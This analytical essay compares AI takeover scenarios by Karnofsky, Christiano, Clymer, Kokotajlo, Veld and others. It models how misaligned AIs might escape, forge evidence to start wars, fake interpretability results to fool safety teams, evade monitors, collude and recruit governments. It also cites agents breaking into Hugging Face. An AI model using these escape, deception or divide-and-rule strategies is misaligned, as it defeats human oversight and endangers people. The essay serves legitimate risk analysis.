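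*N* = *T* / (*r* × 31.5 million)

copies for a year. Karnofsky sets *T* at 10³⁰ and *r* at 10¹⁴, figures based on a report by Ajeya Cotra, who later helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. *N* then comes to about 320 million. The world has roughly 5 billion people of working age, so the copies would equal about 6% of them. They would outnumber the American armed forces by more than 100 to one.

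The copies would not yet match humanity, so their next step would be to multiply. Each could do the work of a well-paid scientist, software engineer or trader, and they could use their earnings to rent more computers. Their research could also reduce the computation that each copy needs. Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions and that their economy could become at least as big as the human one. He doesn't mention that they could also work longer hours. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, while a copy could work more than 8,700, so 320 million copies could put in as many hours as 1.4 billion people.

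Because people could still unplug the computers, the copies would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run safely and build robots and weapons. They might pay or threaten people to rent property for them, or deceive a company about what its own servers were doing. If they already operated enough military drones, they might defend some territory themselves or make a deal with a government. Once the headquarters was strong enough, AIs all over the world would join its attack. Humans could shut down those they caught, but would then lose the use of their own servers and robots.

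Karnofsky thinks people might be in even more danger if they had instead been cautious and run very few human-level AIs. A single escaped AI would have little competition for computers. It could copy itself, make money and rent more computers through human allies, and this might look to outsiders like an ordinary trading business.

The headcount depends heavily on rough estimates. If each copy needed ten times as much computation, which is Cotra's central estimate, *N* would fall to 32 million. But Karnofsky says that using all her central estimates would give a higher figure than his, presumably because training would also take much more computation. In *analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic doubts that people would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within about a year, or that so many would be useful outside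 certain industries. The critic still finds an AI takeover plausible and doesn't think Karnofsky needs such large numbers.

Karnofsky's argument requires the AIs to coordinate, which he assumes from the start. He says the balance of power that some people expect if many companies and governments have AIs won't protect humans if the AIs side with one another, because the outcome would then depend on the total strength of AIs against that of humans.

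Karnofsky treats all of humanity as one side, which is the best case for humans. This makes his argument stronger, since AIs that could beat a united world could presumably beat a divided one too. But even if a united world would defeat the 320 million AI copies, that wouldn't show that people are safe, because they might not unite.

The essay does include divide-and-rule as one possibility among several. A government that sheltered the headquarters would be leaving any coalition against the AIs, as Agent-4's hosts do in Veld's story. Karnofsky also thinks other countries might hesitate to attack a headquarters with human allies and powerful weapons. But the AIs have other ways to get a headquarters, so the argument doesn't depend on a government agreeing to shelter one.

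### Drift without a plotter

Humans could also lose control without any AI attacking them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI takes over without dividing humans. He expects AI to be better at reaching goals that people can measure than at giving them what they really want. For example, a police force could use it to reduce reported crimes by suppressing complaints, and advisers may manipulate investors into falsely believing that they are changing the world. According to a later summary of the discussion, these AIs are not narrow tools without goals. The scenario does not require them to plot together, though.

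A blocking coalition would have trouble forming in this world, because people may never agree that things have gone wrong. Many are getting richer, and experts disagree about whether the changes are bad. Some states may slow down anyway, but they quickly fall behind economically and militarily. This resembles the race in *AI 2027*, except that no AI uses it as an argument.

The second half of Christiano's post does include AIs that seek influence. An AI that wants influence has good reason to perform well in training, so training may favour it over AIs with the intended goals. Such AIs behave helpfully until society depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Then a crisis, perhaps a conflict between states, leads a few of them to stop cooperating, and the failure spreads. Unlike U3, which has to start its own war, these AIs can wait for humans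 to start one.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that doesn't require any influence-seeking AIs. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people largely because they need people to function. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Governments rely on people to pay taxes and on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. If AIs did all this work better, the same institutions could keep running with much less pressure to do what people want. Some states that live on oil revenue are already a mild example, because they need their citizens' taxes less and can more easily ignore what those citizens want.

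Competition drives the change. A company that insists on close human oversight will lose business to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human soldiers and planners may fall behind its rivals. In an invented example, careful companies start with half of a market and grow by 2% a year, while the rest grow by 7%. The careful companies' share falls to about 28% after 20 years and 13% after 40. Their managers may understand what is happening, but none of them can stop it alone.

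They could stop it by agreeing on common rules, but Kulveit and colleagues consider why they might not. Companies that profit from replacing people will use some of the profit to influence laws and public opinion. Some remedies also create new problems. If a government taxes AI profits to support its citizens, they come to depend on it, while it no longer depends on them. It could also use AI to shape what they read and believe, which might make it harder for them to organise.

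People in this scenario become less able to act together, but this isn't divide-and-rule, because no AI has made a move that kept them from uniting. Such a world would still be convenient for a misaligned AI. Companies and governments would already be giving AIs more power to keep up with their rivals, so the AI would only have to encourage them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and another gradual scenario for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose power. This is a lot to assume about a process that could take decades. Mass unemployment might bring in governments that restrict AI, or lead to unrest that closes chip factories, and either would give people another chance to regain control. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that a country that restricted AI would fall behind the others. The outcome would depend on whether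 enough countries acted at about the same time.

### What decides which story an author tells

An AI's lead over humans largely determines whether a takeover story needs the AI to divide them. If an AI has a 99% chance of beating a united world, dividing its opponents can add at most one percentage point, and a failed forgery could expose it. Bostrom's AI is in roughly this position. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally, which put their chance of takeover at only 10%, have much more to gain. The AIs of *Gradual Disempowerment* have no common plan, so they have no reason to divide anyone. Divide-and-rule therefore suits an AI that can plot but can't be confident of winning alone. Clymer's U3 is an exception, because it divides humans even though it expects to win anyway.

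Speed matters because people need time to form a coalition before an AI can break it up. SuperSummary's *Plot Summary* of *Superintelligence* says Bostrom thought AI was more likely to pass human level quickly or moderately fast than slowly, so a single project might dominate the world. *The Problem* likewise argues that human-level AI will probably soon lead to superintelligence. Clippy becomes almost unstoppable in about a week, which is too short for governments to negotiate a treaty or for Clippy to sabotage one. The events of *AI 2027* take years, which leaves time for committees and summits.

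A commenter on *The Problem* argued that the case for takeover becomes much more complicated if AIs about as good as humans exist for several years before superintelligence. Governments would have had time to decide whom to trust, and a misaligned AI might have to win some of them over, as Agent-4 does. Christiano similarly expects something closer to the traditional story of a sudden takeover if progress is fast enough.

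An AI's choices also depend on whether people trust it. Clippy has escaped from an experiment and fears that its makers are hunting it, so it steals money and breaks into computers. Agent-5 already has the government's trust, so it can get what it needs by giving advice.

In Karnofsky's slower story, *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, AIs also gain trust through ordinary work. They manage companies' finances, help politicians write laws and run fleets of drones. When someone proposes a pause, company leaders reply that a less careful competitor or another country would go ahead. Researchers eventually find signs that many AIs want as much power as they can get, but others claim to have shown that the AIs are safe. Some of these people may be sincere or careless, and the AIs may have bribed or manipulated others. Bribery or manipulation would help to discredit the warnings, but the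 rivalry that prevents a pause existed before the AIs interfered.

*It’s 2030 and we fucked up* finds *AI 2027* much more realistic than the Sable story because it depends less on a sudden leap in ability and more on AIs working inside believable companies and security agencies. The essay still considers both unlikely. Today's models may cheat at a task or ignore obvious limits, but they don't usually pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing something unrelated. The essay expects that any bad outcome from advanced AI would be a "hot mess" of many causes, closer to drift than to a plot.

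The July attack on Hugging Face partly supports this view, because the agents' aim was at least related to their task. But the essay also expresses the hope that models with different instructions won't collude, which would let one model monitor another. The agents' cooperation makes that hope look weaker.

### How common is the move?

| Work | Does an AI divide humans? | How much depends on it? |
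|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | Not in Bostrom's outline | Nothing |
| The Sable story | Not in the main steps of the plot | Nothing; Sable benefits when people work together on a cure |
| *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* | Yes; it discredits researchers, radicalises internet users and frightens leaders | A few days' delay, which may protect the training of Clippy2 |
| *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* | Possibly, through a deal with one government | Little; the AIs have other ways to find a safe base |
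| *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* | Perhaps slightly, by bribing people who dismiss the danger | Little; existing rivalry already prevents a pause |
| *What failure looks like* | No | Nothing, though a human conflict may set off the collapse |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | No | Nothing; competition among humans does most of the damage |

None of these seven works relies mainly on an AI dividing people, and only Branwen's story shows it happening in any detail. Division plays a large part in the scenarios by Clymer, Kokotajlo and Veld, which makes three out of ten in total. That proportion can't be applied to takeover stories in general, because the ten are not a random sample. Those three stand out because division matters so much in them, and the others are well known for different reasons. The writers have also influenced one another. Karnofsky, for example, draws on Bostrom,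 refers readers to Christiano, and thanks Carl Shulman, who later described how an escaped AI might ally itself with a weaker country.

Quarrels and competition that no AI started are much more common in these works than ones an AI provokes. They prevent a pause in Karnofsky's slower story and in *AI 2027*, undermine the internet shutdown in Branwen's story, and drive the whole process in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Most of these authors expect people to have trouble acting together, but few think an AI would have to cause that trouble.

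The three stories that make division central all date from 2025 or later. By then, writers could draw on a real race between American and Chinese companies, which may have made political plots easier to imagine. But the Sable story and *Gradual Disempowerment*, which don't make division central, also appeared in 2025, so the race is at most a partial explanation.

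## How much capability do the plots assume, and how much exists?

The AIs in the three main scenarios can do much more than divide people. U3 creates moulds that no immune system can fight, Agent-5 far outdoes the best humans at AI research, and Agent-4 runs thousands of simulations of possible bioweapons. The political plots may need only a few of these abilities, and researchers have begun to measure some of them in real models. So a reader who doubts that such machines are coming soon may still have reason to take the political plots seriously.

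### What each AI has when it makes its move

The table compares one dividing move from each story. Starting in March 2026, U3 plants evidence of war plans, and it later orders the first shot. In November 2027, Agent-5 promises OpenBrain's committee a decisive victory over China, shortly before the president refuses a pause. In another story, also in November 2027, Agent-4 leaks its weights and writes to foreign leaders. "Used" means the move would fail, or be much less likely, without the capability.

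| Capability | U3 in Clymer | Agent-5 in *AI 2027* | Agent-4 in the AI Futures Project's scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | At least 100 times a human expert's; helpful, not essential | About 100 times a human employee's; used to make prototypes quickly | Not given; not essential |
| Copies | Number not given, in at least four countries; used to watch both governments | 400,000 with a shared memory; the move uses a few teams | A few hidden copies, then one for anybody who downloads it; used, because copies are what it offers |
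| Hacking | Better than a military hacking unit's; used | Superhuman; part of the promise, but not needed to make it | Far better than top experts'; mostly for the rest of the plot |
| Persuasion | An imitated voice and believable messages; used | Better than the best lobbyists'; used, though less might do | A letter suited to leaders' fears, and online propaganda; used |
| Forecasting | Trained to predict world events; used to choose the lies | Knows which evidence would alarm the committee; used | Superhuman; used more for its escape than for the letter |
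| Secrets | Intelligence traffic and valid military codes; used | OpenBrain's emails and messages; used | None needed |
| Trusted position | Secret control of OpenEye's computers; mostly for the rest of the plot | A job inside OpenBrain, where it designed much of its own monitoring; used | None; it hopes to gain one |
| Computing power | OpenEye's data centres and about 10,000 chips of its own; mostly for the rest of the plot | OpenBrain's 20% of the world's AI computing power; mostly for the rest of the plot | Almost none; it writes to leaders partly to get more |
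| Science | New pathogens; only for the rest of the plot | AI research beyond any human's; used to fake reassuring evidence | New pathogens; only for the rest of the plot |

Each AI needs a way to reach the people it wants to divide. U3 breaks into their communications, Agent-5 already works for them, and Agent-4 writes to them openly. An AI could therefore reach people without being good at hacking, either by waiting until they trusted it or by making them an offer even if they didn't.

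U3's thinking speed helps it less than it might seem, because its plot depends on people. If U3 spends six weeks planting clues and thinks 100 times as fast as a person, each copy has the equivalent of more than 11 years to plan. But an assistant still has to write the memo, an informant has to carry it away, and CIA analysts have to discuss it, all at human speed.

The war plot also needs little computing power once somebody has trained U3. In Clymer's story, the escaped copies limit themselves to the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, a type of AI chip, to avoid attention. They use these for tasks such as trading shares and talking to people, and leave slower and heavier work to OpenEye's data centres. Planting a false message takes far less computation than designing a pathogen, so U3 could probably do it from the hidden clusters. Shutting down large data centres might therefore stop the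 biology but not the forgeries, though it would still help somewhat because the most capable copies run at OpenEye and direct the others.

Clymer's plot requires the most capability from the AI, which must get into several secret networks and stay there for months. The AI Futures Project's scenario requires less of the AI but depends more on governments, which must accept help from a system the United States has just called probably misaligned. In *AI 2027*, people give the AI access because it is useful to them.

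### Would a typical lobbyist be good enough?

Kokotajlo and colleagues say that a typical lobbyist's political skill would be enough for Agent-5. They are answering readers who imagine an AI making a loyal official betray his country by typing a few sentences. They left that kind of persuasion out because they aren't sure even a superintelligence could do it to a typical person. Agent-5 is much better than the best human lobbyists, but they say the plot hardly uses this extra skill.

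One way to test the claim is to imagine an ordinary lobbyist doing Agent-5's political work, with the rest of the story unchanged. In November 2027, his job would be easy because the committee already wants a reason to continue. He could show the committee what Agent-5 had built and say that now was the time to win. He wouldn't have to meet the president, because OpenBrain's leaders make that argument to the president in the story.

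The claim is therefore convincing for the refused treaty, which might have failed even without any political work by an AI. However, the lobbyist can promise a decisive victory only because Agent-5 is so capable. A single copy of Agent-5 is twice as far beyond the best human genius at AI research as that genius is beyond a typical OpenBrain scientist. If the company's best model were only slightly better than China's, the promise would be unconvincing.

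The lobbyist would also struggle to hide the evidence, because building Agent-5's fake mind-reading tool takes research skill that no lobbyist has. OpenBrain's staff can still read all of Agent-5's code, but they can't understand it. If they could, the safety team might find proof of what it suspects, and the lobbyist would have a much harder case to argue.

By December, no human lobbyist could do the job, because it involves advising nearly every senior official at once. So the claim holds for political skill but not for capability in general. Kokotajlo and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they list Agent-5's other advantages, such as giving better advice than anyone else and reacting faster to events. The distinction affects how soon such a plot could happen. An AI with a lobbyist's political skill and today's research ability might help to keep a race going, but it probably couldn't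 hide its aims from a competent safety team for long.

### How persuasive are current models?

Before language models could argue well, people had to play the persuasive AI. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiment, one person plays an AI and tries to talk another, the guard, into letting it out, and the guard wins by refusing. *AI 2027* mentions that in later games without Yudkowsky, the AI player won some and lost others. This is mild evidence that people overestimate their own resolve, but the players were volunteers in a game.

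*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test with real models, made up of four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. Each then chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. The typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. To find the effect of persuasion, the researchers compared the ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

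Some of the human persuaders had come through a four-round tournament that began with 1,154 people. Others were elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The best performers in these groups could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Change in agreement compared with the unrelated chat | Lead of the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|
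| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 people selected by the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| An AI held to human speed and message length | About the same as the coached debaters | 4.2 points |

The unrestricted AI moved opinion by about 13 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each of the 275 human persuaders was, and none scored higher than the AI. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of humans.

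Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, it did no better than the coached debaters. This suggests that the AI wins mainly by supplying more information, though its messages also have to be as good as a champion's.

That result applies differently to the three plots. U3's call to the warship is short and spoken, so U3 can't give the officer many facts and has to rely on a familiar voice and the right codes. Agent-5 is in a better position, because it can answer every doubt with a report or a prototype faster than its critics can write. Agent-4 could do something similar if a leader replied to its letter, but the leader would probably show the answers to advisers before acting on them.

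The experiments are still far from testing whether an AI could deceive a government. Participants talked to one persuader for a few minutes about policies they had no power to decide, while a CIA analyst has weeks, colleagues and other sources. The AI's lead was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points instead of 7.0. Most importantly, the experiments tested a different skill. The AI argued for a position, whereas U3 plants evidence and lets analysts conclude for themselves that China will invade.

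Another of the experiments measured people's actions as well as their stated opinions. The AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. A small donation is much easier to obtain than a vote for war, but the result counters the objection that people merely pretend to agree with a chatbot.

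Persuasive AI might also help whoever is telling the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues used models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, so a liar would be unlikely to have the only persuasive one. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario thought an honest AI such as Elara-3 would need to be far more persuasive to win people over, because most wouldn't care enough to listen. The experiments can't settle this, since the researchers paid people to listen and never had two AIs compete to persuade the same person.

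### Breaking in and being let in

*AI 2027* is unusually specific about its models' hacking skills. It predicts that an early model will match a top professional team on hacking tasks that take the team four hours. By the race ending, Agent-4 can replace 200 top experts working for a month. It would complete 95% of their tasks more cheaply or quickly, and would more likely than not find a way to take over some of the servers it runs on.

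U3's war plot seems to need capability closer to Agent-4's than to the early model's, because U3 must stay hidden in two governments' networks for months. For comparison, the notes to *AI 2027* describe the strongest kind of state hacking operation as having a $1 billion budget and 1,000 dedicated experts. According to the notes, China could mount one against OpenBrain, but American intelligence would at least notice the preparations.

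In July 2026, real AI agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, which removes one reason for calling U3 fanciful. But a navy's command network should be much harder to enter. The agents also left enough evidence for investigators to reconstruct what they had done. U3's plot takes several months and fails if either government discovers the intruder in that time.

Better AI hacking may not make such a plot easier over time, because defenders will have AI too. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he argues that cheap AI programmers could fix bugs that companies now leave alone, and that even a small hospital could afford AI that monitors its network all day. AI might eventually help prove mathematically that important software is free of certain kinds of flaws.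 He accepts that attackers could have the advantage for a while if they adopt the tools sooner.

He assumes that the AI guard is loyal, unlike U3 and Agent-4, which both let foreign spies steal them. A government that used the same model to write its software, check it and watch for intruders would have gained little protection from that model.

An AI may also get access without breaking in. Barak says that nearly a billion people now use ChatGPT, and that the US executive branch has adapted to AI much faster than Congress or the courts. This is far less than the access Agent-5 has to senior officials. But such access depends on officials' choices as much as on the AI's ability, so it could grow quickly even if models stopped improving.

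Officials could also make themselves harder to divide by limiting what an AI remembers. Barak suggests that AI monitors could be allowed to see more classified material because people can erase an AI's memory after it reads something secret, which they can't do with a human inspector. Erasing its memory would also make it harder for an adviser like Agent-5 to trade favours between officials. If each conversation began with an empty memory and the copies had no hidden way to exchange messages, Agent-5 would know about only one official's doubts at a time. However, an adviser with no memory is much less useful.

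### Planning against opponents

A divider also has to predict how people will react. In Clymer's scenario, OpenEye's engineers teach U3 to do this by having it think for hours about what will happen in 2025, using only older information, and then training it to reach similar answers quickly. The method is plausible because the engineers already know what happened and can grade each forecast. But no past record shows how Chinese leaders respond to a forged warning of an American strike, so U3 would be relying on its general understanding of people.

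The closest early test of whether an AI could make and break alliances was the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so they can break their promises. In 2022, Meta's Cicero played 40 games online against people and scored more than twice their average. This showed that a machine could combine conversation with planning when the rules, the map and the players' aims were all known. Governments don't follow a complete set of known rules, and checking a suspicious message can take weeks.

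Soon afterwards, in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran war games in which five language models played the leaders of fictional countries, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. All five tended to escalate, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now old. The study also tested what a model might do if people put it in charge of a country, whereas U3 has to make human leaders escalate while it stays hidden.

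Models have since become much better at long chains of reasoning. Barak's essay gives the example of an OpenAI model that disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. A summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages, and Barak takes this as clear evidence that the model can make and carry out long plans. But a mathematical problem stays the same while a model works on it, whereas the CIA might react to U3's plan in ways that ruin it. Anyone can also check a finished proof, but U3 couldn't be sure its plan was good until the war had started.

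### Can a long plan survive in a chaotic world?

Clymer compares U3 to a chess grandmaster who is already a queen ahead. Barak had earlier argued against this kind of comparison. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including hacking, but doubt that it will have a large advantage at what they call "three-dimensional chess", meaning long plans too complicated for people to follow.

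Their main reason is that large social systems are chaotic. Many people interact and small events have large effects, so far enough ahead, even an excellent forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Extra intelligence therefore helps less as plans get longer.

A standard way of describing chaos shows why. Let ε be the error in what a forecaster knows today, *d* the time it takes for the error to double, and Δ the error at which the forecast becomes useless. The forecast then lasts for

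*T* = *d* × log₂(Δ / ε).

If forecasting errors double at a steady rate, a forecaster whose knowledge is 1,000 times more accurate can see only about ten doublings further ahead, since 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. That is about ten extra weeks if errors about a crisis double every week, or ten extra days if they double every day. Politics doesn't follow a formula this neat, but the example shows how knowing far more can improve foresight only modestly.

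Barak and Edelman add evidence from human careers. Among Swedish men who took the army's entrance tests, heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2. The company heads earned three times as much as the doctors. If raw intelligence mattered most for long-range leadership, one might expect the company heads to have scored higher than the doctors. This is weak evidence about AI, because all these people are within the normal human range and the figures can't show what someone far outside it could do.

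They are also sceptical about manipulation. They say that anyone who has tried to talk a child out of a toy knows how little a large advantage in intelligence can achieve. The persuasion experiments partly support this, because the AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write at their pace. But an AI outside the experiments doesn't have to write at that pace, and the adults in the experiments did change their minds.

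In Clymer's story, U3 wants the war to become nuclear but fails because events are too chaotic to control. Clymer writes that "even AI superintelligence cannot dictate the course of history." U3 still wins, because a planner that can keep changing its plan needs to predict only the next few steps. When the nuclear war doesn't come, U3 releases its pathogens anyway. Agent-4 likewise gives up on war after the measured American response and asks for a deal.

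A plan to divide people may also be less vulnerable to unpredictable events than other long projects are. An alliance of 20 governments needs all of them to behave as expected for years, so someone trying to prevent it may need only one or two to leave, and it may not matter which. U3's plan doesn't depend on what starts the war or who wins it, as long as both sides use up their missiles. But unpredictable events can also expose a plot, for instance if a confused official telephones someone U3 hadn't expected him to call.

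Barak describes a path to war that involves no plotter. Job losses and a terrorist attack lead the American government to keep its best AI secret, and China starts its own secret programme. Each side fears the other, until one believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first. An AI that wanted a war in such a world might need to do very little, though it would have trouble knowing whether its interference had mattered.

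### Who is advising the humans?

Barak and Edelman also argue that people facing a scheming AI will have help from AI engineers and advisers that do limited tasks and have no long-term goals. These helpers would give people much of the scheming AI's technical ability, so its advantage would be small if its long-term planning adds little.

This fits the AI Futures Project's scenario fairly well, where American officials make better and better decisions once they start consulting Elara-3, while the governments that consult Agent-4 make worse ones. It fits *AI 2027* badly because Agent-5 gives the committee its engineering, its advice and most of its information, so the people have no separate assistant to help them against it.

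Barak and Edelman distinguish an AI adviser, which explains how each decision will improve something measurable such as revenue, from an AI chief executive, which would follow a strategy nobody else could understand. They doubt that a sensible company board would blindly trust such a chief executive. Agent-5 gets past this obstacle by remaining an adviser. Each of its proposals offers a clear benefit, such as a better power plant or a stronger weapon, and people judge it by its results. By mid-2028, they almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations, which makes it the chief executive in practice.

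They wrote their essay when GPT-3 was a leading language model. At the time, they wrote that reinforcement learning, which can train a system to pursue distant rewards, had achieved very little outside games and similarly simple settings. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train their leading models. The argument about chaos doesn't depend on the earlier premise, but the expectation that most useful AI would have only short-term goals now seems less likely to be right.

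By July 2026, Barak had partly come round to the opposing view. His later essay says that a player with a large advantage in intelligence could predict an opponent's strategy and find moves the opponent didn't know existed. He still thinks this could favour defenders if well-meaning people control most of the world's computing power and use it wisely. In *AI 2027*, though, OpenBrain's computing power runs Agent-5, so having more of it doesn't help the people who think they control it.

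Barak's main objection is now more about AIs' goals than their capabilities. He calls the failures of today's models "bounded misalignment" because they are still related to the assigned task. If that continues, monitors don't have to be weaker than the models they watch, as OpenBrain's are. He expects misalignment to either grow or shrink as models help build their successors, and is optimistic that developers can make it shrink.

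Clymer asks critics who say that his experiments would take too long, or that governments would respond differently, to remember the difference between a young blogger writing on a Sunday afternoon and a nation of superintelligent machines. This is a reasonable warning against treating his plan as the best one available. But the same reply could be made to any objection to any plot, and Clymer himself was dissatisfied with what he calls a "superintelligence of the gaps". Critics can argue more firmly from the measurements. An AI can already out-argue a champion debater by text, but nobody has shown that one can keep two governments deceived for a week.

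## Is dividing humans easier than beating them by force?

An AI that could defeat every government at once would gain little by dividing them first. A weaker AI might still win if some of its opponents stayed out of the fight, wore each other down or changed sides. Dividing people can therefore greatly reduce the strength an AI needs. But it takes skills that fighting doesn't, and an AI caught trying may leave its opponents more united than before.

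### A model of strength

Suppose all of humanity acting together has a strength of 100, and the stronger side always wins. An AI would then need a strength of more than 100 to take over by force.

Now suppose the AI divides people first. Countries with a combined strength of 30 stay neutral, others use up 20 fighting each other, and a country with 10 joins the AI. That leaves 40 to oppose the AI. With its ally's 10, the AI needs just over 30 of its own.

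More generally, let *n* be the strength that stays neutral, *w* the strength that people waste on fighting each other, and *j* the strength that joins the AI. The AI's own strength *x* must satisfy

*x* + *j* > 100 − *n* − *w* − *j*, or *x* > 100 − *n* − *w* − 2*j*.

Recruiting a country weakens one side and strengthens the other, so it is worth as much as keeping two countries of the same strength neutral. This helps explain how Cortés got so far with so few men of his own. But allies can switch back, and if the country with 10 returned to the human side, the AI would need more than 50.

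Neutral countries may not stay neutral. Suppose an AI with 31 units of military strength, plus 10 from an ally, defeats opponents with 40 but loses 15 in the fight. Its side has 26 left, while the neutral countries have 30. So the AI must win with few losses or rebuild before the neutral countries act. In Clymer's story, U3 can rebuild because its hidden bases produce weapons faster than the surviving armies can replace theirs.

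The model assumes that humans start out perfectly united, so it overstates the AI's effect. Existing rivalries might leave only 60 of the 100 willing to fight. The AI would then need just over 60 to win without dividing anyone, and its own efforts would explain only the fall from 60 to 30.

The model also leaves out the main way division helps the AI in *AI 2027*. Rivalry between the United States and China leads both governments to build robots and weapons and put AIs in charge of them, which raises *x* but doesn't remove many of Agent-5's opponents. An AI that started with a strength of 5 might reach 120 this way, and could then beat everyone even if they united.

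Dividing humans takes less force than fighting them but more skill, and researchers have no common scale on which to compare the two. An AI with a strength of 31 might be much too weak to fight the world's armies. But to divide humans, it might need to understand governments better than any AI has so far shown it can.

### The risk of exposure

U3's war plot has about six steps that could fail. U3 has to get into both governments' networks, convince the CIA, convince Chinese leaders, obtain valid military codes, persuade the officer to fire, and stay hidden until both sides have spent their missiles. If the steps are independent and each has a 90% chance of success, the whole plan has about a 53% chance (0.9⁶). That falls to 26% if each step has an 80% chance, and rises to 94% if each has a 99% chance.

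The steps probably aren't independent. An AI that can fool the CIA can probably fool Chinese intelligence too, so its overall chance of success may be higher than 53%. But one failure could alert people and make the remaining steps harder. Some failures wouldn't set the AI back much. If nobody had picked up the false memo about Taiwan, U3 could have tried again the next week.

Exposure is worse than ordinary failure because it may unite the opposition. An AI with a strength of 31 that expected to face 40 might suddenly face most of the 100. Let *F* be its chance of winning if it doesn't try to divide anyone, *D* its chance if division works, and *E* its chance if people expose the plot. With a six-step plan of the kind above, it should try to divide people only if

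0.53 × *D* + 0.47 × *E* > *F*.

The table applies this to two imaginary AIs.

| | Strong AI | Weak AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning without dividing anyone (*F*) | 95% | 3% |
| Chance if division works (*D*) | 99% | 25% |
| Chance if people expose the plot (*E*) | 80% | 1% |
| Overall chance if it tries to divide people | 90% | 14% |

Trying lowers the strong AI's chance of winning by five percentage points but more than quadruples the weak AI's, though most of the weak AI's attempts would still fail.

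U3 is more like the strong AI, but being exposed would harm it less than is assumed in the table. Clymer writes that U3 has embedded itself so deeply in OpenEye's computers that people would need nearly six months to remove it. U3 doubts that OpenEye would accept such a delay with competitors close behind. This competition therefore makes it safer for U3 to start a quarrel between countries.

Exposing a misaligned AI might not unite people against it. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the American government announces that Agent-4 is probably misaligned, and more than a dozen countries host it anyway. In Clymer's, a plague threatens both the United States and China, and they sign an emergency treaty within weeks of being at war. Neither has to take the other's word for the plague, whereas the warning about Agent-4 comes from a government that many of its hosts already distrust.

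### Damage and secrecy

A war can also destroy things the AI needs. Copies of U3 are running in Chinese data centres when American strikes hit data centres there. Some Chinese missiles fly towards California, where OpenEye's most secret research team works. Clymer doesn't say how much computing power U3 loses, but U3 can withstand some losses because it has hidden bases.

Chips are hard to replace, especially if the war is over Taiwan. Suppose Taiwan's factories add 3% to the world's stock of AI chips each month. If missiles destroyed 60% of the stock, a month's production would equal 7.5% of what was left, so the factories would matter much more just as armies were fighting around them. In one of the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises, conventional missiles destroyed much of the world's computing power, and Taiwan became even more important.

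Forgery and recruitment require secrecy and access to governments. A pathogen requires neither once it has been released, because its effect doesn't depend on what people believe. An open attack by a large enough army of robots wouldn't require secrecy at any stage.

However, building the weapons may require secrecy. U3 sets up biotechnology companies with real directors and runs laboratories in countries with weak regulation. Its workers think they are looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. One morning they find a dead ferret covered in yellow fuzz, and any of them could have reported it. So direct force also depends on steps that could fail. If U3's biological plan had four such steps, each with a 90% chance of success, it would succeed about 66% of the time, not far above the figure for the war.

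U3 carries out both plans but doesn't need both to succeed. If the officer had refused to fire, U3 could still have released its pathogens. But an investigation of the false order might have led to the laboratories, so an AI confident in its weapons would have had good reason to leave the CIA alone.

### Does division replace force or prepare for it?

The writers of these scenarios disagree about whether dividing humans would work better than beating them by force. The scenarios can't settle the question, because the writers decide who wins.

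In Clymer's story, U3's pathogens wouldn't reach the crews of nuclear submarines or fighter pilots in makeshift shelters, and U3 worries that these survivors might destroy its new bases while the bases are still small. U3 expects to win that fight anyway, so Clymer treats dividing humans as preparation for an attack that would probably have succeeded without it.

The war seems to help U3. When American and Chinese forces later find U3's camps, they have few long-range missiles left. Many of those hit decoys, and U3 appears at first to be losing. With full stockpiles, the two countries could have hit many more camps, including real ones. Clymer doesn't say whether this would have changed the result, but U3's confidence suggests that he thinks it wouldn't.

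Veld, who wrote the AI Futures Project's scenario, sees the role of division differently. He gives Agent-4 and its Chinese ally a 10% chance of takeover, and that chance depends largely on turning humans against each other, even though the two AIs already control missiles and drones in several countries. He evidently thinks that even well-armed AIs would lose to people who didn't let themselves be divided. But 10% is low even with division as an option, so his scenario is also evidence that dividing people isn't easy.

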